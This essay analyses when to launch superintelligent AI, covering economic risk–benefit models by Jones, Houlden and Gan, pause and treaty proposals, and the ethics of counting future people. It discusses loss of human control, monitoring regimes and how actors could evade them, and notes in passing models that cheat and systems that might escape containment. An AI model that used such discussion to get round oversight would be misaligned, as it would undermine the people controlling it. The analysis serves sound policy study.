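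### Curing disease is not the same as ending ageing

An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. If medicine halved the death rate at every age, a 70-year-old would face the risk that a 62-year-old faces now, and people would live about eight years longer. Cutting it by 95% would add about 35 years. Doubling life expectancy from 75 to 150 without slowing ageing would require death rates hundreds of times lower at every age.

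So Amodei could be right about most diseases and wrong about living to 150. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but concedes that most of the gain came from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, and that slowing ageing would need different methods. Longer life is the largest possible benefit, but it is among the hardest to test because researchers might have to wait a lifetime for results. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biological measure of ageing, which would let them avoid that wait.

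### How much risk extra wealth is worth

Aligned AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. In the first of the paper's two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs. Jones made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off. People decide in advance how long to run the AI, and if they survive, they keep their new standard of living for good.

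Call yearly consumption per person c, and the wellbeing, or utility, that it brings u(c). Death has a utility of zero. The extra utility from one more unit of consumption is u′(c). If growth is g and the yearly risk of extinction is δ, running the AI for another year has two effects:

- Consumption rises by g × c, which adds g × c × u′(c) to each person's utility every year from then on.
- There is a chance δ of losing everything, at an expected cost of δ × u(c) every year from then on.

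The two effects last equally long and apply to the same people, so the length of the future and the size of the population cancel out. Another year is worthwhile if g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c), which rearranges to u(c)/(c × u′(c)) < g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for the average American, since people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10% divided by the yearly risk of 1%, or ten. People should therefore run the AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk were 2%, the right side would be five, which is less than six, so they should never switch it on.

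How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether someone starts poor or rich. Economists use a number called γ (gamma) to measure how quickly utility levels off. It is 1 in the logarithmic case and higher when utility levels off faster.

| γ | Years to run the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total chance that everyone dies |
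|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Under logarithmic utility, halving the AI's yearly risk to 0.5% would raise the total chance of extinction from 33% to 50%, because people would run it for 140 years, until they consumed over a million times as much as today. With a γ of 2, the total risk would rise only from 4% to 5%. I doubt that people who were already so rich would value extra consumption that much, so the lower rows seem more believable.

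Richer people should accept less risk in exchange for more consumption, because they gain less from it and have more comfortable lives to lose. Extra money might buy a poor family its first refrigerator and a rich family its fourth television, but both families would die if the gamble failed. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. The limit is 1.7% for the average American and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice as much.

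In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. But they are also much richer, and in this model that should make them more cautious unless their γ is unusually low.

### How much risk a longer life is worth

In Jones's second model, people face all of the danger at the moment they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting in four cases, including two in which AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

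| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little if γ is 2 or 3, because utility then has an upper limit. If γ is 2 and the average American's wellbeing today is scored as six, the limit is seven. Ordinary growth would also take people much of the way to that limit without AI.

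Longer life doesn't lose its value in this way, because each extra year is another year in which to enjoy everything a person has. A longer life also directly offsets the danger, since someone who would otherwise die of cancer may not care much whether cancer or AI kills them. That is why a cautious person who would accept only a 2% risk for faster growth would accept a 27% risk if AI also halved the death rate.

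But Jones's model assumes people face the same chance of dying at every age, so halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Because real death rates rise with age, halving them would add only about eight years. The next table keeps Jones's discount rate of 1% a year, net of births, and ignores any gain in wealth.

| What AI achieves | Life expectancy, starting from 100 | Highest acceptable launch risk | The same without discounting |
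|---|---|---|---|
| Halves death rates at every age | 108 | 4% | 7% |
| Prevents 95% of deaths at every age | 135 | 13% | 26% |
| Doubles life expectancy, as Jones assumes | 200 | 25% | 50% |
| Keeps everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old | 1,400 | 46% | 93% |

Cures for most diseases might therefore justify a launch risk of roughly 13%, but justifying a risk of 25% or more would require defeating ageing. The last row uses Bostrom's figure for life expectancy after a successful launch. Even a life that long would justify a risk of less than 50% if people discount the future by just 1% a year.

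These limits assume that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, a view that would lower the limits.

### Growth and pauses without the AI

Jones's first model assumes that all growth stops when the AI is switched off, which makes switching it off look worse than it would be. Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *'The AI Dilemma'*, lets ordinary growth of 2% a year continue. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should then run the AI for 15 years instead of 37, which lowers the total chance of extinction from 31% to 14%.

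Houlden also tests a six-month pause before people switch on an AI that would bring 30% growth. The pause reduces the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The added safety outweighs the lost growth only if utility doesn't level off quickly and either people discount the future very little or the pause achieves the larger reduction.

The post then calculates the best length of pause, and its original table showed that few cases justified any pause. In August 2025, Houlden announced that the code had an error. It had looked only for the best choice among pauses of similar length, so it could miss a long pause that was better than none when a short one was worse than none. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the table missed, so the table is no longer good evidence against pausing.

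### Paying to lower the risk

Governments could also spend money to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the COVID pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person.

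The model's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending equal to one year's output would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that people who care only about their own lives should spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of output, but it is zero in a third of them.

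These figures seem far too high. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, but reducing the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The formula in the March 2025 version appears to count one year of lost consumption, although the spending would last ten. If we count all ten years, the best amount in the main case is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount rises to 8.3% of output if the risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Many of the people who worry most about AI put the risk at least that high, so heavy spending would still be justified by their estimates.

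A smaller budget is much easier to defend. In an October talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) proposes spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American output. Over ten years that would cost each American about $3,000, which would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of death by 0.03 percentage points. Jones also suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety work, since the companies don't bear all the risk they create.

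### What narrower AI could deliver

The acceptable risk depends on how much superintelligence adds to what people could get without it. Suppose AI too limited to threaten humanity could raise life expectancy from 100 to 135. Going on to build a superintelligence that raised it to 200 would then justify a launch risk of about 14%, compared with 25% without the narrower AI. If the narrower AI could reach 150, the limit would be 10%, and if it could reach 190, less than 2%.

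Narrow tools have already achieved a good deal. AlphaFold, which does little besides predict the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize. But Amodei's forecast is about a "virtual biologist" that invents methods, designs experiments, and runs them by controlling robots or instructing people. He says the most common misunderstanding of it is to picture AI as a tool for analysing data. A virtual biologist would need to make long plans and act on them without supervision, so on his account much of the medical benefit comes from the same abilities that would make a misaligned system dangerous.

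Even so, millions of artificial researchers at about the level of a Nobel Prize winner would be enough to fulfill his forecast, without any intelligence far beyond the best humans. Developers could restrict these researchers to biology and to laboratories that people control. A much more intelligent system would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes a conjecture that beyond some point, more intelligence makes little difference. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a greater intelligence would learn more from each experiment and design faster ones.

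If the conjecture is right, superintelligence would add little to medicine but would also be less able to defeat humanity, which weakens the claims about both doom and benefits. The case for stopping at narrower AI is strongest if extra intelligence helps more with taking over the world than with curing disease. That could well be true, since hacking computers and manipulating people can take hours, while testing a drug against ageing may take decades.

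## Whether waiting makes the launch safer

The best launch date under Bostrom's timing rule depends heavily on how fast safety research lowers the risk, just as the case for postponing an operation depends on how fast surgeons are improving. Nobody has measured that rate for AI. Researchers have no AI catastrophes to count, so they can measure only things that may be related to the danger, such as how often a model cheats. Amodei argues that researchers can learn much more from current models than from those of 2023, but he gives no figure.

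How quickly research reduces the danger matters because a pause may not last long. If each month of research removes 8% of the remaining danger, halving the danger takes about eight months. At 2% a month, it takes nearly three years, and a rival that kept working could be well ahead by then.

The economist Gan (2026) asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* what a government could safely promise without knowing the figure. Suppose it wants to keep the monthly danger from AI below a ceiling and ensure that no advance arrives more than a year late, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead. Whether it can do both depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

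### Danger from standing still and from moving

Gan separates two sources of danger, following Bostrom's 2014 book. State hazard comes from operating a model and builds up every month the model is in use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far AI advances, but not on how fast.

Slowing down therefore doesn't make AI safer by itself. Suppose it takes ten months to get from today's models to superintelligence. Operating the models adds a hazard of 1% a month, and the steps add 20% in total, so the hazards sum to 30%. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), which here is 26%. At half the speed it takes 20 months, the hazards sum to 40%, and the probability rises to 33%. But if people used the extra time to learn how to halve every hazard, the probability would fall to 18%.

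In Gan's model, the hazard in any month is:

(state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger from the current model and all later ones.

An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so more safety research means fewer services or slower capability progress. Safety research also has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that a company moving at full speed uses 5% of its computing power for safety, and that raising this to 100% would make it learn about safety only 2.7 times as fast.

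### Learning first

Gan's main scenario covers the period from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, here meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Three quarters of that risk comes in the last three months. The company's computing power doubles every six months throughout.

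Gan then considers a policy of learning first, in which the company stops developing stronger models for a year and puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows its original development path, exactly a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research that would have needed half of its computing power a year earlier needs only an eighth.

| Period | Customers | Capability research | Safety research |
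|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 18 months | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Learning first, months 1 to 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Repeating the path, months 13 to 30 | 0% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

The ceiling on the whole industry's hazard is about 4.9% a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. If safety research is as productive as Gan's scenario supposes, that takes at least 17 months, even with every chip used for safety research. The government can allow 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as supposed, no policy can keep both promises. Learning first keeps both if research is at least 69% as productive as supposed. Between those figures, Gan's results don't show whether any policy can keep both.

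If research is 69% as productive as assumed, learning first leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 88% at full speed by Gan's formulas. If research is fully as productive as assumed, the risk is 2% with learning first and 75% at full speed.

Customers would lose 13% of the value of the AI services they could have had over five years. They would get nothing for the first two and a half years, but computing power grows so fast that most of the five-year value comes near the end. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the loss would be 43%. In a milder version, with seven and a half months of learning and some services while the company repeats the path, customers would lose 4.1% of the value and an 8% risk would remain, but this works only if research is fully as productive as assumed.

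Gan assumes that the company's computing power keeps doubling whatever the company does. That is hard to believe if the company has no sales for 30 months, unless a government pays for the chips.

The cost in services also leaves out people who die waiting for better medicine, but on this scenario's numbers, counting them doesn't change the conclusion. A year's delay would lead to the deaths of at most about 0.75% of the world's population, which assumes AI would otherwise have ended all deaths as soon as it arrived. If only a tenth of catastrophes killed everyone, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% would still save 6.7% of the population on average.

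### Where the numbers come from

The 75% figure is a judgment from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The project says it is highly uncertain and offers the number "for the sake of example". It also guesses that strict regulation could lower the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would produce that improvement and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be. Each month of research, at the usual 5% of computing power, would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. The model is therefore not evidence that waiting works, because it starts from the judgment that about a year of extra time would nearly halve the risk.

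A rate of 8.3% a month compounds to 64% a year, which is faster than most of the rates Bostrom considers. The next table applies Gan's formula to other rates. The second column gives the shortest possible time to bring the final model under the ceiling, with every chip used for safety work.

| Danger removed per year at usual spending | Shortest time to meet the ceiling | Possible within 30 months? |
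|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 years | No |
| 25% | 5 years | No |
| 50% | 26 months | Unknown, because capability research also needs chips |
| 64% (Gan's scenario) | 17 months | Yes |
| 70% | 15 months | Yes |

Someone who expects safety progress of 10% a year should therefore not be reassured by the 8% risk under Gan's policy. They might still want to wait, since in Bostrom's models waiting several years is often optimal at that rate. But they would have to give up either the ceiling or the one-year deadline.

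Gan also reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the 57% and 69% thresholds stayed the same. But Gan lowered the ceiling in proportion each time, to about 0.2% a month in the 5% case. A government that thought the danger was small and kept the original ceiling would need much less from its researchers.

### Whether to pause early or late

In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the start. A month's pause produces new knowledge that reduces all the danger still ahead, but it also adds a month of exposure to the current model. At the start, the hazards still ahead sum to 1.39. A month of research at the usual spending cuts that sum by about 0.119, while operating the first model for another month adds only 0.002. By month 16, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model is itself dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge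 to make safer.

Bostrom thinks a pause would help most once AGI exists, because access to the real system would bring a "safety windfall". The AI Futures Project also cares most about slowing down late, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI can help with alignment. The people who supplied the numbers for Gan's scenario disagree with its main result on timing.

The disagreement comes from the main scenario's assumptions that a month of research is equally productive whenever it happens and that everything learned from weak models still works on strong ones. Gan tests what happens without them. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the first day to the tenth month. Even then, the date makes little difference, since pausing immediately leaves a 30% risk and pausing at the best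 time leaves 27%.

But Bostrom's windfall is much larger than a tripling. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year before AGI and by 70% a year just after, which is about 23 times as fast. Gan's test doesn't cover a jump of that size.

The harm from a late pause also depends on what people do with the dangerous system while they wait. In Gan's model, people keep using it. Bostrom has in mind a system that developers have finished but not yet released widely. If they can keep it contained, waiting is less harmful than Gan's figures suggest, but there is least reason to expect containment to work for the systems that most need it.

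Gan and Bostrom are closer on timing than they seem. In Gan's first month, AI can already do all software engineering, and it outperforms the top experts a year and a half later. AGI would probably arrive between those two points, so a pause that is early for Gan would be fairly late for Bostrom, who considers scenarios in which AGI is 20 years away.

### A treaty, a ten-year delay and a monthly cap

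The most restrictive recent proposal is a draft treaty from MIRI, published in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until superintelligence can be built safely, which they think might take decades.

The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which used about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

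The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, a restriction its authors say they dislike but consider unavoidable. They use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run too small to need monitoring could produce a model as capable as the largest one the treaty allows today.

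In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a less drastic plan, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, companies in several countries would keep improving their models slowly under a "verified slowdown". They would disclose everything except the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work. Rodriguez and Cox add that the plan would still involve extremely fast economic growth.

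The AI Futures Project's August proposals need only the American government. They include:

- a temporary pause, with companies using all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research;
- a cap on the existential risk each company may create, such as 1% a month.

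The forecasters consider the cap the best option if regulators can make it work. Outside assessors would have the same access as a company's employees and would estimate the risk the company was about to create. A company that found a safer way to build AI could then move faster, whereas the other rules would still hold it back.

A cap of 1% a month would still let the risk add up quickly. If three companies each stayed exactly at the cap, the chance of catastrophe would reach 30% after a year and 60% after 30 months. The forecasters themselves point out that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours. The assessors would also have to distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 3%, even though experts can't agree whether the total risk is nearer 5% or 50%. The companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates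 to punish a company it disliked.

Minimum shares are easier to enforce. Auditors would find it hard to decide what counts as safety research, but the duty to publish means they mostly wouldn't have to, because a company that secretly used its safety allowance to improve its models would have to give the results to its competitors.

Gan points out that these rules also fail in different ways. Fixed minimum shares make the length of the delay predictable but leave the risk dependent on how productive safety research is, while a cap limits the monthly risk but could make the delay very long. If research were half as productive as in the main scenario, a company would have to delay 25 months or more, instead of 12, to stay under Gan's cap. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%, because the world would spend longer with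 each dangerous model.

| Proposal | Who has to agree | What it limits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Training runs, chips and research | Until superintelligence is safe to build |
| *AI 2040*, July 2026 | The United States, China and other major powers | The speed of progress | Until 2040 |
| American pacing, August 2026 | The American government | Computing power, use of AI in research, or monthly risk | About a year, unless China joins |

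### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. The treaty's supporters have answers to the main ones, though some answers are better than others.

The most obvious danger of waiting is that the work moves to less careful companies or less cooperative countries. Scher and colleagues agree that a halt has to be worldwide. Their plan is to track chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Intelligence agencies would look for existing chips by tracing sales, watching for heavy electricity use and listening to whistleblowers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Inspectors would visit in person, because they can't yet check from a distance what a chip is doing. Countries that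 refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and if necessary members would disrupt their projects.

Research is harder to monitor than chips because it can be done on a whiteboard. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, few enough for governments to interview. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. The authors admit that a secret state project might still succeed, and that leaders might have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the treaty.

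A pause could also shift AI development to the military. If a government stopped its companies but exempted its security agencies, the work would continue with less public scrutiny and more interest in weapons. The treaty addresses this fairly well on paper, because its limits also apply to governments and its inspections are meant to reassure the United States and China about each other. Bostrom accepts that a verified ban on all new frontier systems might avoid the problem. The problem remains a serious objection to a pause by one country.

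The third danger is stored-up computing power. If chips and methods kept improving during a pause, AI could leap forward afterward, giving the world no chance to get used to the stages in between. In Gan's model, the extra computing power helps. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points, because the company later gets through the most dangerous stages faster. But that result depends on assuming that large, rapid steps are no more dangerous than small ones, which people who worry about a leap deny.

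Scher and colleagues would restrict research to limit the stock of new methods, but they would let existing chips remain in use. They concede that a country that broke the treaty could then move quickly. If everyone had dismantled their chips and factories, it might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the weaker version partly because governments are more likely to accept it. *AI 2040* includes a plan for "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably so that neither side could gain by breaking the deal and advancing quickly.

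Finally, a pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even without procrastinating, the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety research. The proposed treaty has conditions for lifting the halt, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broad agreement that the methods will work on superintelligence. It leaves the details open and suggests that leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

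Each added condition makes a permanent ban more likely. If five conditions each had an independent 80% chance of being met within 20 years, the chance of meeting all of them in that time would be only 33%. Scher and colleagues would accept the risk of a permanent ban. They think a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders could always end a longer one early. The fixed date in *AI 2040* answers Bostrom better, although governments that had delayed for ten years could presumably delay for another ten.

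He also fears that enforcing a pause would require a powerful system of control that could turn totalitarian. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, and propose to limit it through narrow legal authority and oversight by several countries. Their main reply is that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a good reply to someone who expects such an outcome, but it is less persuasive to anyone who expects several companies and governments to have similar AI.

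There is a case for stopping before anyone knows a pause is needed. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can predict which model will be the first dangerous one. Once it exists, they argue, governments have to control how people use AI as well as how it is trained, which is much more intrusive. They say governments would also have to do this once AI can do much of the work of developing AI. Amodei reported in September 2026 that AI was already greatly speeding up work on its successors, so a treaty designed for 2025 may need stricter controls than its drafters hoped.

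### How soon a rival would catch up

Bostrom is relatively favorable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and can't last forever, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But it may be too short to achieve much.

Estimates of how soon others would catch up are rough, and they come from people who favour slowing down. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

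In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead at four to eight months, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The second figure is longer because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and methods, and would have fewer new ones to copy. Racing ahead may not protect the lead, because American companies can't yet keep a determined foreign government out of their computers. If they built a superhuman model, China might get it soon afterward. A slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security before they built one.

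Gan's one-year deadline comes from the longer of these estimates for an American halt. The table applies Gan's formulas to the other estimates, keeping the same ceiling. The percentages show how productive safety research is relative to the main scenario, in which it removes 64% of the danger per year.

| Time before a rival catches up | Both promises are impossible below | Learning first keeps both at or above |
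|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 72% | 91% |
| 12 months | 57% | 69% |
| 24 months | 41% | 48% |

With only six months, safety research would have to be almost as productive as the scenario supposes. If an agreement between the United States and China gave researchers two years, they would need to be only half that productive. But if research removed only 10% of the danger each year, meeting the ceiling would take at least 14 years, and only a halt that nearly every country joined could last that long.

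## Whether future people and AI minds count

At present death rates, about 870 million people would die during a 14-year halt. Someone who counts only people now alive has to weigh those deaths against the added safety. If everybody who might live later also counts, the added safety may far outweigh those deaths, because there could be so many future people. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still prefer launch dates decades apart.

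### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time, and humanity would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. The figure is far higher for minds that run on computers. A star might power 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 such minds. Humanity would then lose about 10^29 potential lives for every second of delay.

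Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. Suppose a civilisation that reaches the stars lasts a billion years. A year's delay would lose a billionth of that future. Because extinction would lose all of it, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point saves a hundredth on average, so it is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom summarised his advice to utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, as "Minimize existential risk!" The phrase "astronomical waste" originally meant the loss from delay, but many people now use it to mean the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*.

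Bostrom's figure of 10 million years depends on giving full weight to the distant future. If people discounted later wellbeing by 1% a year, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about one year. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting, but a constant risk of extinction has a similar effect. A civilisation that always faced a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would survive for 1,000 years on average, and the same cut would then justify a delay of about ten years. Bostrom's figure therefore holds only if humanity becomes almost perfectly safe.

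### What Bostrom says about the difference

Bostrom's 2026 paper recommends a fairly early launch even at high risk, using reasoning he had described in 2003. He wrote then that if nobody now alive would live to enjoy the resources of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each existing person. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people, that would be a disaster comparable to world poverty, but it wouldn't outweigh every other concern. However, he thought there was at least about a 1% chance, on any reasonable estimate, that some existing people would live that long. Someone who holds the person-affecting view should then care about speed, because "it is crucial that extant people be saved". *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of his 2014 book, reports the same point.

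So the two papers don't contradict each other. In the new one, Bostrom cites his old result that very long delays can be best on the impersonal view. In a note above the LessWrong version, he says he had planned to analyse that view again but put it off because the text was already long, and that the analysis "might never get done".

Oliver Habryka objected on LessWrong that real governments do care whether humanity survives. Bostrom replied that governments are even further from giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is a fair defence of starting with existing people, but the paper leaves out future people, and counting them can reverse its advice.

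### One launch, two dates

Bostrom cites a simple model, published by Binder in 2021, in which the only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and achieves its potential. In the model, launching AGI either ends humanity or makes it safe. Until the launch, something else might end humanity, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

Let δ be the yearly background hazard to humanity and P the launch risk. If people launch after t years, their chance of success is e^(−δt) × (1 − P). Suppose P falls at a continuous rate r. Waiting a little longer then has two effects, measured per year:

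- The launch becomes safer, which adds rP to the chance of success.
- Humanity might end first, which subtracts δ(1 − P).

People should wait while rP is larger than δ(1 − P), and launch when the launch risk, P, has fallen to δ/(r + δ). When P is small, this is roughly the point at which its yearly fall, rP, equals the background hazard, δ.

Suppose the risk from launching AGI starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 5% a year. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity should wait 46 years, until the risk reaches about 2%. Under Bostrom's timing rule, with a personal death rate of 2.5% a year, people should launch at any risk below 32%, so they should launch now.

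The two rules are almost the same formula. If success ended death altogether, Bostrom's threshold would be m0/(m0 + r). This is Binder's formula with a person's yearly chance of dying in place of humanity's. In this example, a person is 25 times as likely to die in a given year as humanity is, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two thresholds.

| Wait | Launch risk | Expected years for people now alive | Chance that humanity comes through |
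|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 | 80% |
| 10 years | 12% | 967 | 87% |
| 20 years | 7% | 802 | 91% |
| 46 years | 2% | 457 | 94% |

In this model, 69% of the people now alive would die before the 46 years were up. That estimate is too high, because a constant annual death rate of 2.5% exaggerates early deaths. At the real rate of 0.75%, the best wait under Bostrom's rule would be about ten years, or somewhat less once we allow for ageing. A large gap remains, but an immediate launch is no longer the best choice on the person-affecting view.

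The impersonal view doesn't always justify a long wait either. Under Binder's condition, a background hazard of 0.01% a year would justify waiting 92 years, but a hazard of 1% would justify less than four, and at 1.25% or more people should launch immediately. Someone who cares about all future generations and thinks a nuclear war will probably end humanity this century could want AGI as urgently as a dying patient does. Bostrom also cites a 2020 paper in which Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening a dangerous period, even if it temporarily raises the risk.

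The impersonal view does not support a permanent ban either. In Binder's model, a constant background hazard eventually ends humanity, so even a very dangerous launch is better than never launching. But the model assumes that all successful launches are equally good, and it leaves out futures worse than extinction.

Binder also noticed that safety research could backfire. A government that feared for its own survival would use a higher hazard than humanity's, so it would accept a riskier launch. A new safety technique might lower the risk just enough for that government to go ahead, when everyone else would be better off if it waited.

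### Whether a life that never starts is a loss

In a 2025 analysis of extinction by superintelligence, the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, which involves the suffering and early deaths of the last people, from being extinct, which means that nothing people value happens afterwards. Torres leans towards the view that only going extinct can be bad. On that view, nothing terrible would have happened if a superintelligence used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years. The 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable.

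The person-affecting view gives roughly Torres's answer, and its main appeal is that nobody suffers by never being born. It also keeps possible people from outweighing existing ones. If 10^23 people could live at once for a billion years, there would be about 10^30 lives, and the eight billion people alive today would be a negligible share of the total. For this reason, Barnett rejects the longtermist case for caution, which rests on the value of the far future, and says he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous.

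But the person-affecting view leaves out people most of us think we should care about. As Bostrom pointed out in 2003, almost any large decision changes which sperm meets which egg, and so changes who will exist in the distant future. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and it poisons a town in the year 2400. With a different policy, the victims would never have existed and other people would be living there. Since the victims' lives may still be worth living, on this view the government has harmed none of them.

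The view would also have let earlier generations risk our existence. Suppose people in 1900, who had 40 years left on average, could have taken a gamble with a 5% chance of living 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction. It would have been good for them, because it offered 70 expected years instead of 40. If they had taken it, probably nobody alive today would have been born.

Barnett's objection is a good reason not to add up possible lives without limit, but it doesn't show that they count for nothing. Someone could think human extinction much worse than eight billion separate deaths without thinking it 10^20 times worse. Some of the losses also don't grow with the number of possible lives. Torres notes that, besides future happiness, we would lose things such as science, art and projects that take many generations.

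### What to do when unsure

Bostrom has said that the person-affecting view might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", in which each moral view gets influence in proportion to how plausible it seems. A view doesn't get more influence in the parliament because more would be at stake if it were correct. If we instead multiplied each view's stakes by the probability that it is correct, then with 10^30 lives at stake, even a 1% chance that the impersonal view is right would settle almost everything in its favour.

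Suppose that, for the launch in the table, each view's preferred date scores 1 on that view and the other view's preferred date scores 0. A person who gives the two views equal weight should then wait about 17 years, while someone who gives the impersonal view less than about 22% of the weight should still launch now.

This scoring is only one way to divide influence, but a compromise looks attractive however we divide it, because the first years of waiting add the most safety. A ten-year wait improves humanity's chances about half as much as a 46-year wait would, and present people lose less than a quarter as much. A person who is unsure should therefore usually accept some delay, but less than the impersonal view recommends.

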